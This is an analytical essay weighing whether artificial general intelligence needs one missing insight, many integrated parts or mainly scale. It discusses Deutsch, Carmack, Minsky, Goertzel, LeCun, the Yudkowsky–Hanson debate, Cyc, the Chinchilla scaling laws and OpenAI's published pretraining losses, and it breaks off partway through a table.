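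People can do physics and chimpanzees can't, but the genetic part of that difference is a modest amount of information that evolved in six or seven million years. That is very little time for many complicated new mechanisms to evolve. The human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has mostly the same parts. Dean, Corrado and Shlens (2012), in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex*, ask whether a cortical design that scales well could explain the difference in ability. If it could, the last step to general intelligence might have been mostly an increase in brain size.

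The argument is sound as a limit on inherited information, but it provides little evidence about the number of ideas. At 40 characters a line, 775 megabytes can hold about 19 million lines of computer code, and even the useful tenth can hold nearly two million. A program of that size could contain hundreds of separate inventions.

Another weakness of the chimpanzee comparison is that a small change can have a large effect only because of what is already there. A software company might turn a good program into an excellent one by changing a thousand lines, but a rival who had only those lines wouldn't have a working program. The chimpanzee brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution in perception, movement, memory and social life. AI developers don't start with those abilities and have to reproduce whichever turn out to be necessary. Yudkowsky and the economist Robin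 Hanson later disagreed about, among other things, what the human-chimpanzee gap shows about AI.

The genome also leaves out everything people learn. A newborn can't do physics, and a child who grew up without language or teaching would never learn to. Part of our lead over chimpanzees may come from thousands of years of accumulated culture rather than from our brains. The genome should therefore be compared with the code that trains an AI model, not with the finished model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or about 2,600 human genomes, while the code that trains it is vastly smaller.

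Finally, DNA works inside a cell that already has the machinery to read it. A gene for a protein doesn't need to include instructions for folding the protein, because physics determines how it folds. An engineer who wanted the same behaviour in software might have to code some of that physics. So the genome's length is an unreliable guide to the program's length, although an AI wouldn't need to imitate most of the chemistry.

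### The missing theory of knowledge

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and pioneer of quantum computing, believes that AGI requires one missing philosophical idea. His 2012 essay "Creative Blocks" starts from the universality of computation, which says that a general-purpose computer can simulate any physical process, given enough time and memory. The brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle do whatever the brain does, and Deutsch concludes that AGI must be possible. Yet he thought that sixty years of research had made no progress towards it.

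Deutsch blames a mistaken theory of knowledge. Many AI researchers assume that a mind works by extracting patterns from data and projecting them into the future. Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people guess at explanations and then criticise and test them. Data can refute an explanation but can't produce one. For example, somebody had to invent the idea of curved spacetime, because no number of observations of falling objects contains it.

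This is also why Deutsch thinks ordinary programming methods won't work. For most software, the programmer can specify in advance which outputs are correct. Nobody can do this for a program meant to create new explanations, because writing down the correct outputs would mean having the explanations already. As quoted in an online discussion of *Creative blocks*, he calls the ability to create explanations "qualitatively different from all other functionalities". In his view, somebody has to work out how minds create explanations before anybody can program a computer to do it.

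Deutsch then uses the genome argument himself, reasoning that since people have this ability and apes don't, the information for it must lie in the small difference between their DNA. He thinks it plausible that we need only one more idea to build AGI, although it would have to be one of the best ideas anyone has ever had. This is one of the clearest statements of the one-insight claim, but it depends on apes having none of the ability and on the DNA we share with them contributing nothing to it.

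Deutsch's idea is also incompatible with AIXI. AIXI, Hutter's agent, starts with every possible explanation, uses data to choose among them and tries to collect as much reward as it can. Deutsch thinks knowledge doesn't come from data in this way, and that a mind chooses its own goals. People who agree that intelligence rests on one idea can therefore disagree completely about what the idea is, which is a reason to be less confident in any particular candidate.

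The obvious objection to Deutsch is that computers already seem able to guess and criticise. A reader who commented on *Creative blocks* argued that creativity must be some kind of search, which gets more efficient as the searcher learns from earlier problems. Evolution produced eyes and wings without a theory of knowledge, by varying what existed and keeping what worked. A program can likewise propose many candidate proofs and keep the ones that pass a test, so a programmer who could not have specified the proof beforehand only needs to specify the test.

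Recent results strengthen this objection. Genewein and colleagues list mathematical work that AI systems did in 2026, including a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If producing a new proof counts as creating knowledge, machines have done it without the philosophical breakthrough Deutsch thought they needed.

Deutsch would probably answer that somebody gave the machines the problem and a way of checking the solution. Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and AI* summarises a talk in which Deutsch said that "Progress in AI is not progress in AGI". More recently, he replied to a test Altman had suggested, in which a future GPT-8 solves quantum gravity and explains how it did so. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* reports his reply that one can't test for AGI the way one tests software,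 and that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

Deutsch's argument has some merit, since deciding which problems are worth working on is a large part of good research, and checking a proof is much easier than checking a new theory of history. But if no list of achievements could ever count as evidence, his claim becomes very hard to test. It may also be irrelevant here, because AI that did nearly all cognitive work as well as capable people would be AGI in the sense used in this report, even if it never chose a problem for its own reasons. Such a system might still lack something, as Deutsch claims, but AGI would have arrived without his insight.

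### A handful of ideas and not much code

The programmer John Carmack has guessed that only a handful of fairly simple insights remain before AGI, and that its code will run to tens of thousands of lines instead of millions. One person could write that much. Carmack helped create the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, and has run a small AGI company, Keen Technologies, since 2022. In Dallas Innovates' *Exclusive Q&A*, he put the chance of initial success by 2030 at 60%.

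Carmack bases part of his argument on data. At 30 frames a second, a year of life comes to just under a billion images, which would fit on a thumb drive when compressed. A one-year-old is plainly intelligent after seeing no more than that, so he concludes that the right algorithm wouldn't need the whole internet. This doesn't quite follow, because a baby also starts with whatever evolution built in, which a new algorithm would have to learn or receive from its programmers, and a one-year-old is far from able to do a capable adult's work.

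His estimate of the code's length is easier to believe. Fifty thousand lines of 40 characters come to 2 megabytes, well within the limit set by the genome. Programmers can already write a basic training program for a small language model in a few hundred lines, though it relies on software libraries that contain far more. But the important part of a new method may be only ten lines long and still take researchers twenty years to find.

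Carmack's own work suggests what he thinks is left to solve. In a talk, Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), he described a robot that plays a real Atari console with a camera and a mechanical joystick. He argued that researchers have grown too comfortable with simulations that pause until the AI acts, whereas the real world keeps changing while the AI computes its next move. Three years after founding Keen Technologies, he was still working on what he considers basic unsolved problems.

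A ten-year deadline is much harder to meet if AGI needs several missing ideas rather than one. Suppose researchers have an 80% chance of finding each missing idea by 2036. If AGI needs six, and finding one doesn't help with the others, the chance of finding them all in time is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The real odds would be better if the ideas are related or if some have good substitutes. Still, someone could agree with Carmack about nearly everything, including how little code is left to write, and reasonably bet against AGI by 2036.

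## Why might it need many parts working together?

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, thought it was a mistake to look for a central idea. In his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, he described the mind as a huge collection of simple processes, called agents, that are not intelligent on their own. In the section *30.8 Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he asks what magical trick makes people intelligent and answers, "The trick is that there is no trick." According to *Examining the Society of Mind*, he was not looking for a universal method of inference or a single way of representing knowledge from which everything else would follow.

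### A society of agents

Minsky's best-known example is a child building a tower of blocks. An agent called Builder repeatedly activates another called Add until the tower is high enough. Add uses Find, Get and Put, and Get in turn uses Grasp and Move. Grasp can close a hand around a block, but it contains no information about towers. The skill of building comes from how the agents are connected.

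Better connections can also make a child smarter without any new skill. When someone pours water from a short, wide glass into a tall, thin one, most five-year-olds say there is now more water, and most older children say the amount is the same. Minsky argued that the younger child can already compare heights, compare widths and remember that nobody added any water. The older child has gained a kind of manager, which detects that height and width give different answers and uses the memory instead.

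Minsky thought this variety made people so reliable. When one method fails, another can take over, and a mind can get by with imperfect methods if it remembers how they fail. But his book sketches agents rather than designing a machine, and it doesn't settle how a machine would get thousands of them. Natural selection is a simple procedure, and it produced the whole brain. If one learning procedure could produce all the agents, that procedure might itself be the key insight.

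### Goertzel's argument from limited computing power

AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, can use one procedure for everything only because the theory ignores how much computation it would need. In *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, Goertzel (2017) suggests that an intelligence running on a computer someone could build needs several kinds of memory (for facts, skills, experiences and goals, among other things) and a different way of learning for each. Each method will sometimes face more possibilities than it can search, so the methods have to help each other. Goertzel calls this "cognitive synergy", and getting it to work is the hard part of his approach.

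Help from another method could greatly reduce the search a reasoning program has to do. Suppose the program can take any of 50 steps at each point, and the argument it needs is ten steps long. There are 50¹⁰ possible sequences, or about 10¹⁷. If another method can supply the conclusion of the fifth step, the program has two five-step searches to do instead, with 625 million sequences between them, which is about 150 million times less work. *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) similarly argues against merging all the memories into one because the number of combinations would grow too fast.

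Goertzel also defines what it means for a process to be stuck. For each outcome *P* that the process might bring about, he multiplies four numbers:

stuckness = 1 − max over *P* of (*g* × *c* × *e* × *d*)

Here *g* is how well the outcome would serve the system's goals, *e* is the estimated chance that the process can reach it with the resources it has, and *c* and *d* are the system's confidence in those two estimates. If the best available outcome scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, the product is about 0.04 and the process is almost completely stuck.

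Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, one gets stuck and the other doesn't. Two identical processes have none, because they get stuck in the same situations. Goertzel conjectures that processes with nothing in common also work badly together, because neither can use the other's partial results.

### How OpenCog was meant to work

OpenCog's shared store of knowledge is a network called the Atomspace. Its nodes stand for things and concepts. Its links stand for relationships, and they can join more than two nodes and carry numbers such as probabilities. Several programs read this network and add to it:

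- PLN draws uncertain conclusions from stored facts, using a form of probabilistic logic.
- MOSES evolves small programs by making variations, testing them and keeping the best.
- The pattern miner searches for combinations that turn up often.
- Two further programs create new concepts, one by grouping similar items and the other by blending existing concepts.
- ECAN tracks which items matter at the moment, so that the other programs don't waste effort on the rest.

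Goertzel's example is inferring "Bob is helpful" from "Bob is nice". Suppose PLN has no rule that connects the two, and trying every chain of facts about Bob would take too long. OpenCog could then pass the problem to MOSES as a prediction task. MOSES would use data about other people in the Atomspace to evolve a short program that predicts who is helpful. If niceness turned out to be a good predictor, OpenCog would translate the program back into a logical rule with a probability attached, and PLN would apply the rule to Bob. This is worthwhile if translating the problem, evolving an answer and translating it back take less computation in total than finding the answer by logic alone. Goertzel expects that they will often take far less.

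Translating between methods is a large part of the difficulty. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), Goertzel adds that the specialised methods need access to each other's internal states, because a method that is stuck halfway has no finished answer to pass on. Connecting ten methods directly would take 90 translators, one in each direction for each of the 45 pairs. A shared store avoids most of that work, but then every method has to use a common format, even if it would run better with another.

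Goertzel doesn't show that OpenCog achieved this. He calls his account of its synergies "hand-wavy", and the main mathematical claims are conjectures. About a decade after the project began, nobody had systematically tested whether the two concept-forming programs helped each other, and the programs did not follow the common control scheme that the theory assumes. So OpenCog's failure to reach AGI is weak evidence against cognitive synergy, but it suggests that synergy is hard to build by hand.

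### Neural networks plus symbols

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, thinks AI needs a simpler combination of neural networks to learn from messy data and symbolic programs to apply explicit rules. In an early demonstration, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers using only even numbers, which all end in 0. Given 1111, the network tended to answer 1110, because it had learned each digit separately and the last digit had always been 0. A person would see that the output is the same as the input, and a symbolic program can store that rule with a variable that stands for any number.

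Transformers don't have this particular problem, because they apply the same parameters at every position in the text. Marcus claims more broadly that networks still fail in similar ways when a problem is unlike their training data, and that explicit rules would help.

Goertzel's best example may be AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A symbolic engine deduces everything it can from a geometry diagram. When it gets stuck, a language model suggests an extra point or line, and the engine starts again. This is very close to what Goertzel means by synergy. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems before general models could do as well, but the hybrid design turned out not to be necessary. In 2025, general models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by writing proofs in ordinary language, without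 a symbolic engine.

A hybrid can still be much cheaper. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a purely symbolic program for ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to work out a rule from a few examples. The program solved 13.33% of the public test puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the neural system that had won the previous year's contest, it scored 31.53% on the contest's leaderboard, and Case and Danger report that the combination beats either part alone. Large commercial models had already passed 50% on ARC-AGI-2 by the end of 2025, though at a far higher price per puzzle. So symbolic methods may be more useful for saving money than for doing things neural networks can't.

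### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, agrees that a language model isn't enough but wants every part of the system to learn. His 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes six modules. Perception estimates the current state of the world, a short-term memory stores it, and a world model predicts what would happen after various actions. A cost module scores how bad each predicted result would be, an actor looks for the actions with the lowest score, and a configurator adjusts the other five modules to the task. To cross a room, a robot would predict the results of several routes, reject any that end in a collision, take the first step of the best route and then plan again.

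LeCun wants the world model to predict an abstract summary of the future instead of every detail. A driver needs to predict that the car ahead will brake, but not exactly how the leaves beside the road will move. He also argues that a system that writes one word at a time will go wrong in long answers. If each word has a 1% chance of introducing a fatal error, a 500-word answer has a less than 1% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of being right. This holds only if errors are independent and the model never corrects them. Models trained by reinforcement learning often correct their own errors, which is one reason they can solve problems that take thousands of words of reasoning.

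LeCun's design combines six modules, but he describes the world model as the most complex. Planning by searching through predicted futures is an old technique, so if somebody found a reliable way to learn world models, much of the rest might be known engineering. LeCun is therefore closer to the one-insight view than the number of modules suggests.

### Yudkowsky against Hanson

In *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether the first project to build a self-improving AI would suddenly leave everyone else behind, a question they had first debated on their shared blog in 2008.

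Even Yudkowsky, a leading defender of the importance of deep insights, rejected the claim that AGI was a single insight away. He imagined a small team with "a brain in a box in a basement" that would combine published research with some deep insights of its own. The team would build an AI that could improve its own program and would soon outperform the rest of the world. Asked in effect how many insights were missing, he guessed about ten, each roughly as important as Judea Pearl's work on reasoning about causes, and added, "Definitely not one."

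His main evidence was the gap between people and chimpanzees. He concluded from it that a small change in brain design can make an enormous difference. Hanson replied that the gap came from accumulated culture, which language had made possible. He accepted that something important had happened to our ancestors, but doubted that there were many more changes of that size for AI researchers to find.

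Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is powerful because of the countless specific things in it. Nobody would move to an empty desert city for its better street plan. He also cited economic research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that intelligence depends on having many tools that are not fully general. Yudkowsky thought a mind was more like a car, a machine with a particular design and a single function.

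*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review from the period when GPT-4 was the leading model, compares their side predictions with what had happened by then and gives Hanson a slight edge. Much the same verdict holds at the end of 2026:

| Subject | Yudkowsky expected | Hanson expected | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First route to machine intelligence | AI programs | Copies of human brains, by a small margin | Favours Yudkowsky |
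| Hand-built knowledge | Little use | A resource for other AI projects | Favours Yudkowsky |
| Sharing between projects | Little, because designs differ too much | A lot, because designs converge | Favours Hanson |
| Hardware | Much less important than algorithms | A main source of progress | Favours Hanson |
| Human knowledge | A good design could do without most of it | Machines would have to inherit it | Mostly favours Hanson |
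| Range of one system | Very wide | Narrower, with many separate tools | Favours Yudkowsky |
| Lead of the first project | Sudden and overwhelming | Modest | Favours Hanson, but the real test is still to come |

Yudkowsky's especially bold guess was that a 2008 desktop computer, or perhaps even one from 1996, could probably run a mind about as smart as a person's. Running a model takes far less computation than training one, so the size of Astra's training run doesn't directly refute him, but that run was still far beyond what someone could do in a basement.

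The evidence on how much AI depends on human knowledge is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying a single human game, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. Hanson answered that Go was a narrow task. DeepMind's later program for the more complicated game *StarCraft II* did start from human games, and language models start from an enormous amount of human writing. But Yudkowsky had said in 2011 that an AI built on the right insights would quickly absorb existing knowledge from the internet, which is a fair description of pretraining. Hanson was right that human knowledge mattered, but a general learner could collect it by reading, as Yudkowsky had said.

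It also counts against Hanson that a single network can now write code, translate and discuss medicine. Yudkowsky has said that reality turned out to be even further from Hanson's view than he had argued. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* objects that Yudkowsky didn't clearly predict during the debate that such a simple design would be enough.

They also disagreed about how many insights progress takes, and it is harder to judge who was right about this. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, sets out the case for Hanson's side, which is that the progress of the past 10 to 15 years came from small and medium-sized improvements. A reader of the review replied that GPT-4 was mainly GPT-3 with more compute and a lot of engineering, and that somebody would soon match it with a simple program and at most two new insights.

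Several companies now have models of similar ability and the same basic design, as Hanson expected. But Yudkowsky predicted a sudden lead once AI can improve itself with little human help, and a few years of close competition before that point can't rule it out.

### Forty years of Cyc

Hanson's favourite example of building a mind from content was Cyc, which the AI researcher Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Lenat had previously written a program that rediscovered ideas in elementary mathematics, such as prime numbers, from 115 starting concepts and about 250 rules of thumb, but it eventually stopped producing interesting results. A successor that could also invent new rules of thumb had similar limits. Lenat concluded that AI programs learned slowly because they contained so little knowledge, and that people would have to enter common-sense knowledge by hand.

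Cyc's staff wrote facts in a logical language. To record that Bob is an engineer, for example, they would link an entry for Bob to an entry for engineers through a relation meaning "works as". A reasoning program could then combine such facts into long chains of inference. According to *Obituary for Cyc* (2025), Lenat predicted that once Cyc knew enough, it would begin to learn by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments. In *Cyc*, Liu estimates that the project produced 30 million rules, took 2,000 person-years and cost $200 million, and finds no evidence that it achieved general intelligence.

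Cyc did find customers. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which doctors could ask Cyc to find patients who had developed an infection after a particular heart operation, and Cyc was supposed to explain why it had chosen each one. But the task didn't require as much common sense as a person has, and other companies sold similar services.

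In 2008, Yudkowsky explained why he expected Cyc to fail. He suggested replacing every English word in an AI system with a random string and seeing what still worked. A chess program would play just as well, but most of Cyc's facts would become meaningless links between meaningless labels, because the words had meant something only to the people reading them. The test is slightly unfair to Cyc, since a large enough web of relations does restrict what the labels could mean, and language models also start with only patterns among symbols. But language models have vastly more patterns to learn from, and nobody has to write those patterns down specially for them.

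Cyc is therefore good evidence against entering knowledge by hand, but much weaker evidence that a mind doesn't need a lot of knowledge. It is also some evidence against hand-built integration, because its engineers added more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning modules over the years. Some researchers still want a successor. *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues, 2025), which more than thirty people signed, says that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource persists.

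Other hand-integrated designs have a similar record. Soar, a program that combines several kinds of memory with rule-based decision-making, dates from the early 1980s and has flown simulated military aircraft, but neither it nor any of its rivals has come close to handling as wide a range of tasks as a current language model. These projects had tiny budgets by today's standards, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Still, language models overtook them without anyone first deciding how to divide a mind into parts.

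### Are today's agents integrated systems?

Defenders of the integration view can reply that the leading AI systems are no longer single networks. A coding agent may combine a language model with a search engine, a file of notes, a program that runs tests and several copies of the model working on different parts of the job. suthakamal (2025) argues in *Revisiting Minsky’s Society of Mind in 2025* that engineers are now putting Minsky's ideas into practice, often without realising it. The examples include teams of agents and "mixture-of-experts" models, in which a small trained component sends each piece of text to a few of the model's many sub-networks.

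The mixture-of-experts example supports Minsky more than Goertzel. The sub-networks specialise, but training determines the division of labour, and people often can't say what a given "expert" is for. Teams of copies don't fit Goertzel's definition of synergy very well either. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so they tend to get stuck on the same problems, although giving them different instructions or information helps.

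A model paired with a proof checker is a much better example. The model can invent proofs but makes mistakes, which the checker reliably catches even though it can't invent proofs itself. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. Without the checker, somebody would have to find a valid proof among roughly 95 invalid ones. On very hard problems, the attempts may all fail together, as Goertzel's hundred teams might have, but people can still trust any proof the checker accepts.

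These combinations work, but they were much easier to build than OpenCog. The parts communicate mainly through text and code, which the model can already read and write, so engineers don't need to build a translator for every pair. The model also contributes far more than the other parts. It is still a capable assistant without its tools, while a search engine, a notes file and a proof checker can do very little without the model. Goertzel expected cooperation between the parts to be the hard problem, but for this kind of system most of the difficulty was in building one very general part.

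The success of agents is compatible with the claim that AGI needs only one more insight, because adding tools to a good enough model is known engineering. That reasoning wouldn't apply to a part that has to work inside the network. Continual learning may need such a part, because connecting another tool doesn't change the network's parameters.

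## How far has scaling up a simple method gone?

The language models at the centre of today's agents first learn to predict the next piece of text. Some researchers conclude from these models' success that AGI needs no further key insight. On this view, a general way of learning already exists, and reaching AGI will take much more computation, data and parameters. A deadline would then make more sense, because companies can schedule the purchase of computers but not the discovery of an idea.

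### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the historical case for scale in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He looked back over seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that can use more computation had worked best by a large margin. Researchers kept building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, and they enjoyed it, but the programs stopped improving, and others with cruder methods and faster computers overtook them.

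Chess was one of Sutton's examples. Many researchers had wanted a program that understood the game as people do, and they were dismayed in 1997 when Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through enormous numbers of moves. The same thing happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs full of knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. Sutton thought that search and learning were the two methods that keep getting better with more computation, so people should program machines to make discoveries rather than program in what people have already discovered. Cyc, with its 30 million rules, is close to the opposite of what he advised.

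The essay is good evidence about what kind of method to look for, but it doesn't show that anyone has found the right one. A Deep Blue with a million times more computing power would still only play chess. Sutton isn't convinced that language models are the right method either. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said they use computation on a huge scale but also depend on human writing, and he expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

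### The scaling hypothesis

In 2020, Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on technology, made the bolder claim that once researchers have a network design that works on many kinds of data, they can simply train ever larger versions, and more sophisticated behaviour will keep appearing. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, which had much the same design as GPT-2 but more than 100 times as many parameters. When people showed it a few examples of a task, such as unscrambling words or adding two numbers, it could often do the task itself, although nobody had trained it to.

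The argument depends on what a network has left to learn. A network that predicts text picks up spelling and grammar early, because they help it predict nearly every word. After that, it can improve only by learning things that help less often, such as chemistry.

A large gain in ability can therefore lower the loss only slightly. Suppose one word in a thousand takes reasoning to predict, and a model raises the probability it gives those words from 1% to 90%. Its average loss falls by ln(90)/1000, or about 0.0045. A slight improvement at predicting common words might have lowered the loss more without users noticing any difference.

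### What the scaling laws show

Branwen was partly extrapolating from measurements that Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had published earlier that year. They trained language models of many sizes and found that the loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute. The curve held as compute grew more than a millionfold, and the exact shape of the network had little effect on the loss.

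In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the pretraining loss, calculated with natural logarithms.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data. A token is the piece of text a model predicts at each step, usually a word or part of one.
- E is a floor, which Hoffmann and colleagues put at 1.69. No predictor can get below it, because people have real choices about what to write next.
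- A/N^α is the penalty for having too few parameters, with A = 406.4 and α = 0.34.
- B/D^β is the penalty for having too little data, with B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so ten times as many of both costs 100 times the compute:

| | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameter penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
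|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 6 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Ten times both | 6 × 10²⁵ | 0.038 | 0.086 | 1.81 |
| A hundred times both | 6 × 10²⁷ | 0.017 | 0.045 | 1.75 |

The first step, a 100-fold increase in compute, roughly halves the reducible part of the loss (the part above the floor), from 0.247 to 0.124. Halving it again takes another 100-fold increase. The probability that the model typically gives the correct token (the geometric mean) rises from 14.4% to 16.3% in the first step, compared with 18.5% for a perfect predictor.

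These are steeply diminishing returns. The formula was so influential because it was reliable enough for a company to estimate the loss of a very expensive model from a series of cheap ones before committing the money.

The constants are less certain than they look. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reconstructed the data from the published graphs and found that the formula did not fit it well. Their corrected constants put the floor at 1.82. With these constants, the loss in the same example falls from 1.97 to 1.89, and the reducible part shrinks by 56% instead of 50%. That difference is small, but the floor moved by 0.13, which is more than the loss falls with 100 times the compute. People can therefore be fairly confident about how fast the loss falls without knowing how much improvement remains.

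The formula also assumes a supply of fresh text. The bottom row of the table needs 140 trillion tokens, and Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, point out that nobody is generating another internet's worth of text. They consider it an open question how well AI-written text can fill the gap. They also say that companies now train their leading models with up to 100 times the ratio of text to model size that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run afterwards. The table is therefore a guide to the returns from scale, not to how anyone builds a model in 2026.

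### Prediction as the source of intelligence

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, makes the best current case for the simple method. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the intelligence in modern AI comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. From a distance, modern AI looks like a collection of techniques for different abilities, but he writes that most of those techniques are "harnessing" this intelligence. On this account, a coding agent's tools and instructions matter, but they use intelligence that was already in the network. Goertzel takes nearly the opposite view, that intelligence comes from how the parts cooperate.

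Pachocki calls the network a compressor as well as a predictor, because the two are mathematically equivalent. Greene (2026) explains the equivalence in *Compression and Intelligence*. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, a suitable code can record that token in about −log₂ *p* bits, and anyone with the same model can recover the text exactly. A better predictor therefore produces smaller files, and the average number of bits per token is the pretraining loss, apart from the base of the logarithm.

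To compress data well, a model has to find the regularities in it, which is also the purpose of AIXI's preference for short programs. In 2023 Grégoire Delétang and colleagues at DeepMind used the predictions of Chinchilla, a model trained almost entirely on text, to compress patches of photographs to 43% of their original size and recordings of speech to 16%. PNG and FLAC, standard formats designed for images and sound, compressed them to 59% and 30%. The comparison leaves out the size of Chinchilla itself, which would be many times larger than the saving on any ordinary collection of files. Still, the result suggests that the network had learned something about finding patterns in general, as well as a lot about English.

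### OpenAI's loss curve

Pachocki also published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, as part of a proposal for shared limits on AI development. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) adds one for GPT-4.5. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, notes that the chart uses natural logarithms, so each loss converts to a typical probability:

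| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 42% |
| A model that began to produce major results in mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

These losses are much lower than Chinchilla's because OpenAI tested its models on its own unpublished code, and code is easier to predict than ordinary writing. Small differences between the models multiply over a long passage. For 100 tokens of code, the model with a loss of 0.76 gives the correct sequence about ten billion times the probability that GPT-3.5 does.

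Pretraining loss has fallen very unevenly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Getting from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range would take about three years at the old rate and five or six months at the new one.

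That forecast depends on a trend less than a year old. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the lines. People also noticed the mathematical threshold only after the fact. Yudkowsky responded, in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. I see no reason to expect anyone to do better for 0.70.

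*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) also lists an unknown floor, the lowest possible loss, among the problems Pachocki himself raises. If the floor on OpenAI's code is 0.6, the model at 0.76 has already removed 59% of GPT-3.5's reducible loss, and at the recent rate, loss would reach the floor in about a year. If the floor is 0.3, the model has removed only a third of the reducible loss.

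### Why did the curve bend?

Part of the bend could come from the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for this. But that change came well before 2026, so it casts more doubt on comparisons with the early models than on the bend. The test set is also small, as OpenAI admits. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out.

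Ord also worried more specifically that a test on code might exaggerate newer models' progress, because they train on more code. For *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tested 19 models that anyone can download, using code, web pages and miscellaneous other text. The choice of text made little difference to how well the loss tracked ability. This is reassuring about code in general, but the models came from companies other than OpenAI, and the check can't detect a peculiarity in OpenAI's own test set.

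The forum contributor gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers a more ordinary explanation for the break in the curve than a sudden acceleration in research. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that the break coincides with a model known as Spud, which Greg Brockman described as two years of research arriving at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated improvements and used computing power that it already had but hadn't been able to exploit. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless a better one emerges.

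I find this fairly persuasive because it accounts for the flat stretch as well as the drop. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss had hardly changed in the nearly three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anthropic's curve also fits. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, partly because it had kept falling before then. The two companies use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

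If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow once the company has used up the backlog. Pachocki, however, thinks a similar "avalanche" of advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, and he expects AI to contribute to them, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). The losses of the next few models should help show which view is right.

Whatever the cause, the bend is evidence against a popular claim of 2024 and 2025, that pretraining had stopped improving. Raschka had argued throughout that it was still improving and had merely become boring. He asked for a version of the chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would be useful because the published version doesn't separate the effect of more compute from that of better methods. If the 2022 formula held for OpenAI's code, compute alone could explain the fall from 0.91 to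 0.76, but it would take about three times the compute if the floor were zero and about 80 times if it were 0.6.

### Lower loss is not the same as greater ability

If prediction is where the intelligence comes from, models with the same loss ought to be about equally capable. They often aren't. oaoage gives scores on an index of general capability for several models, alongside their losses:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
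|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
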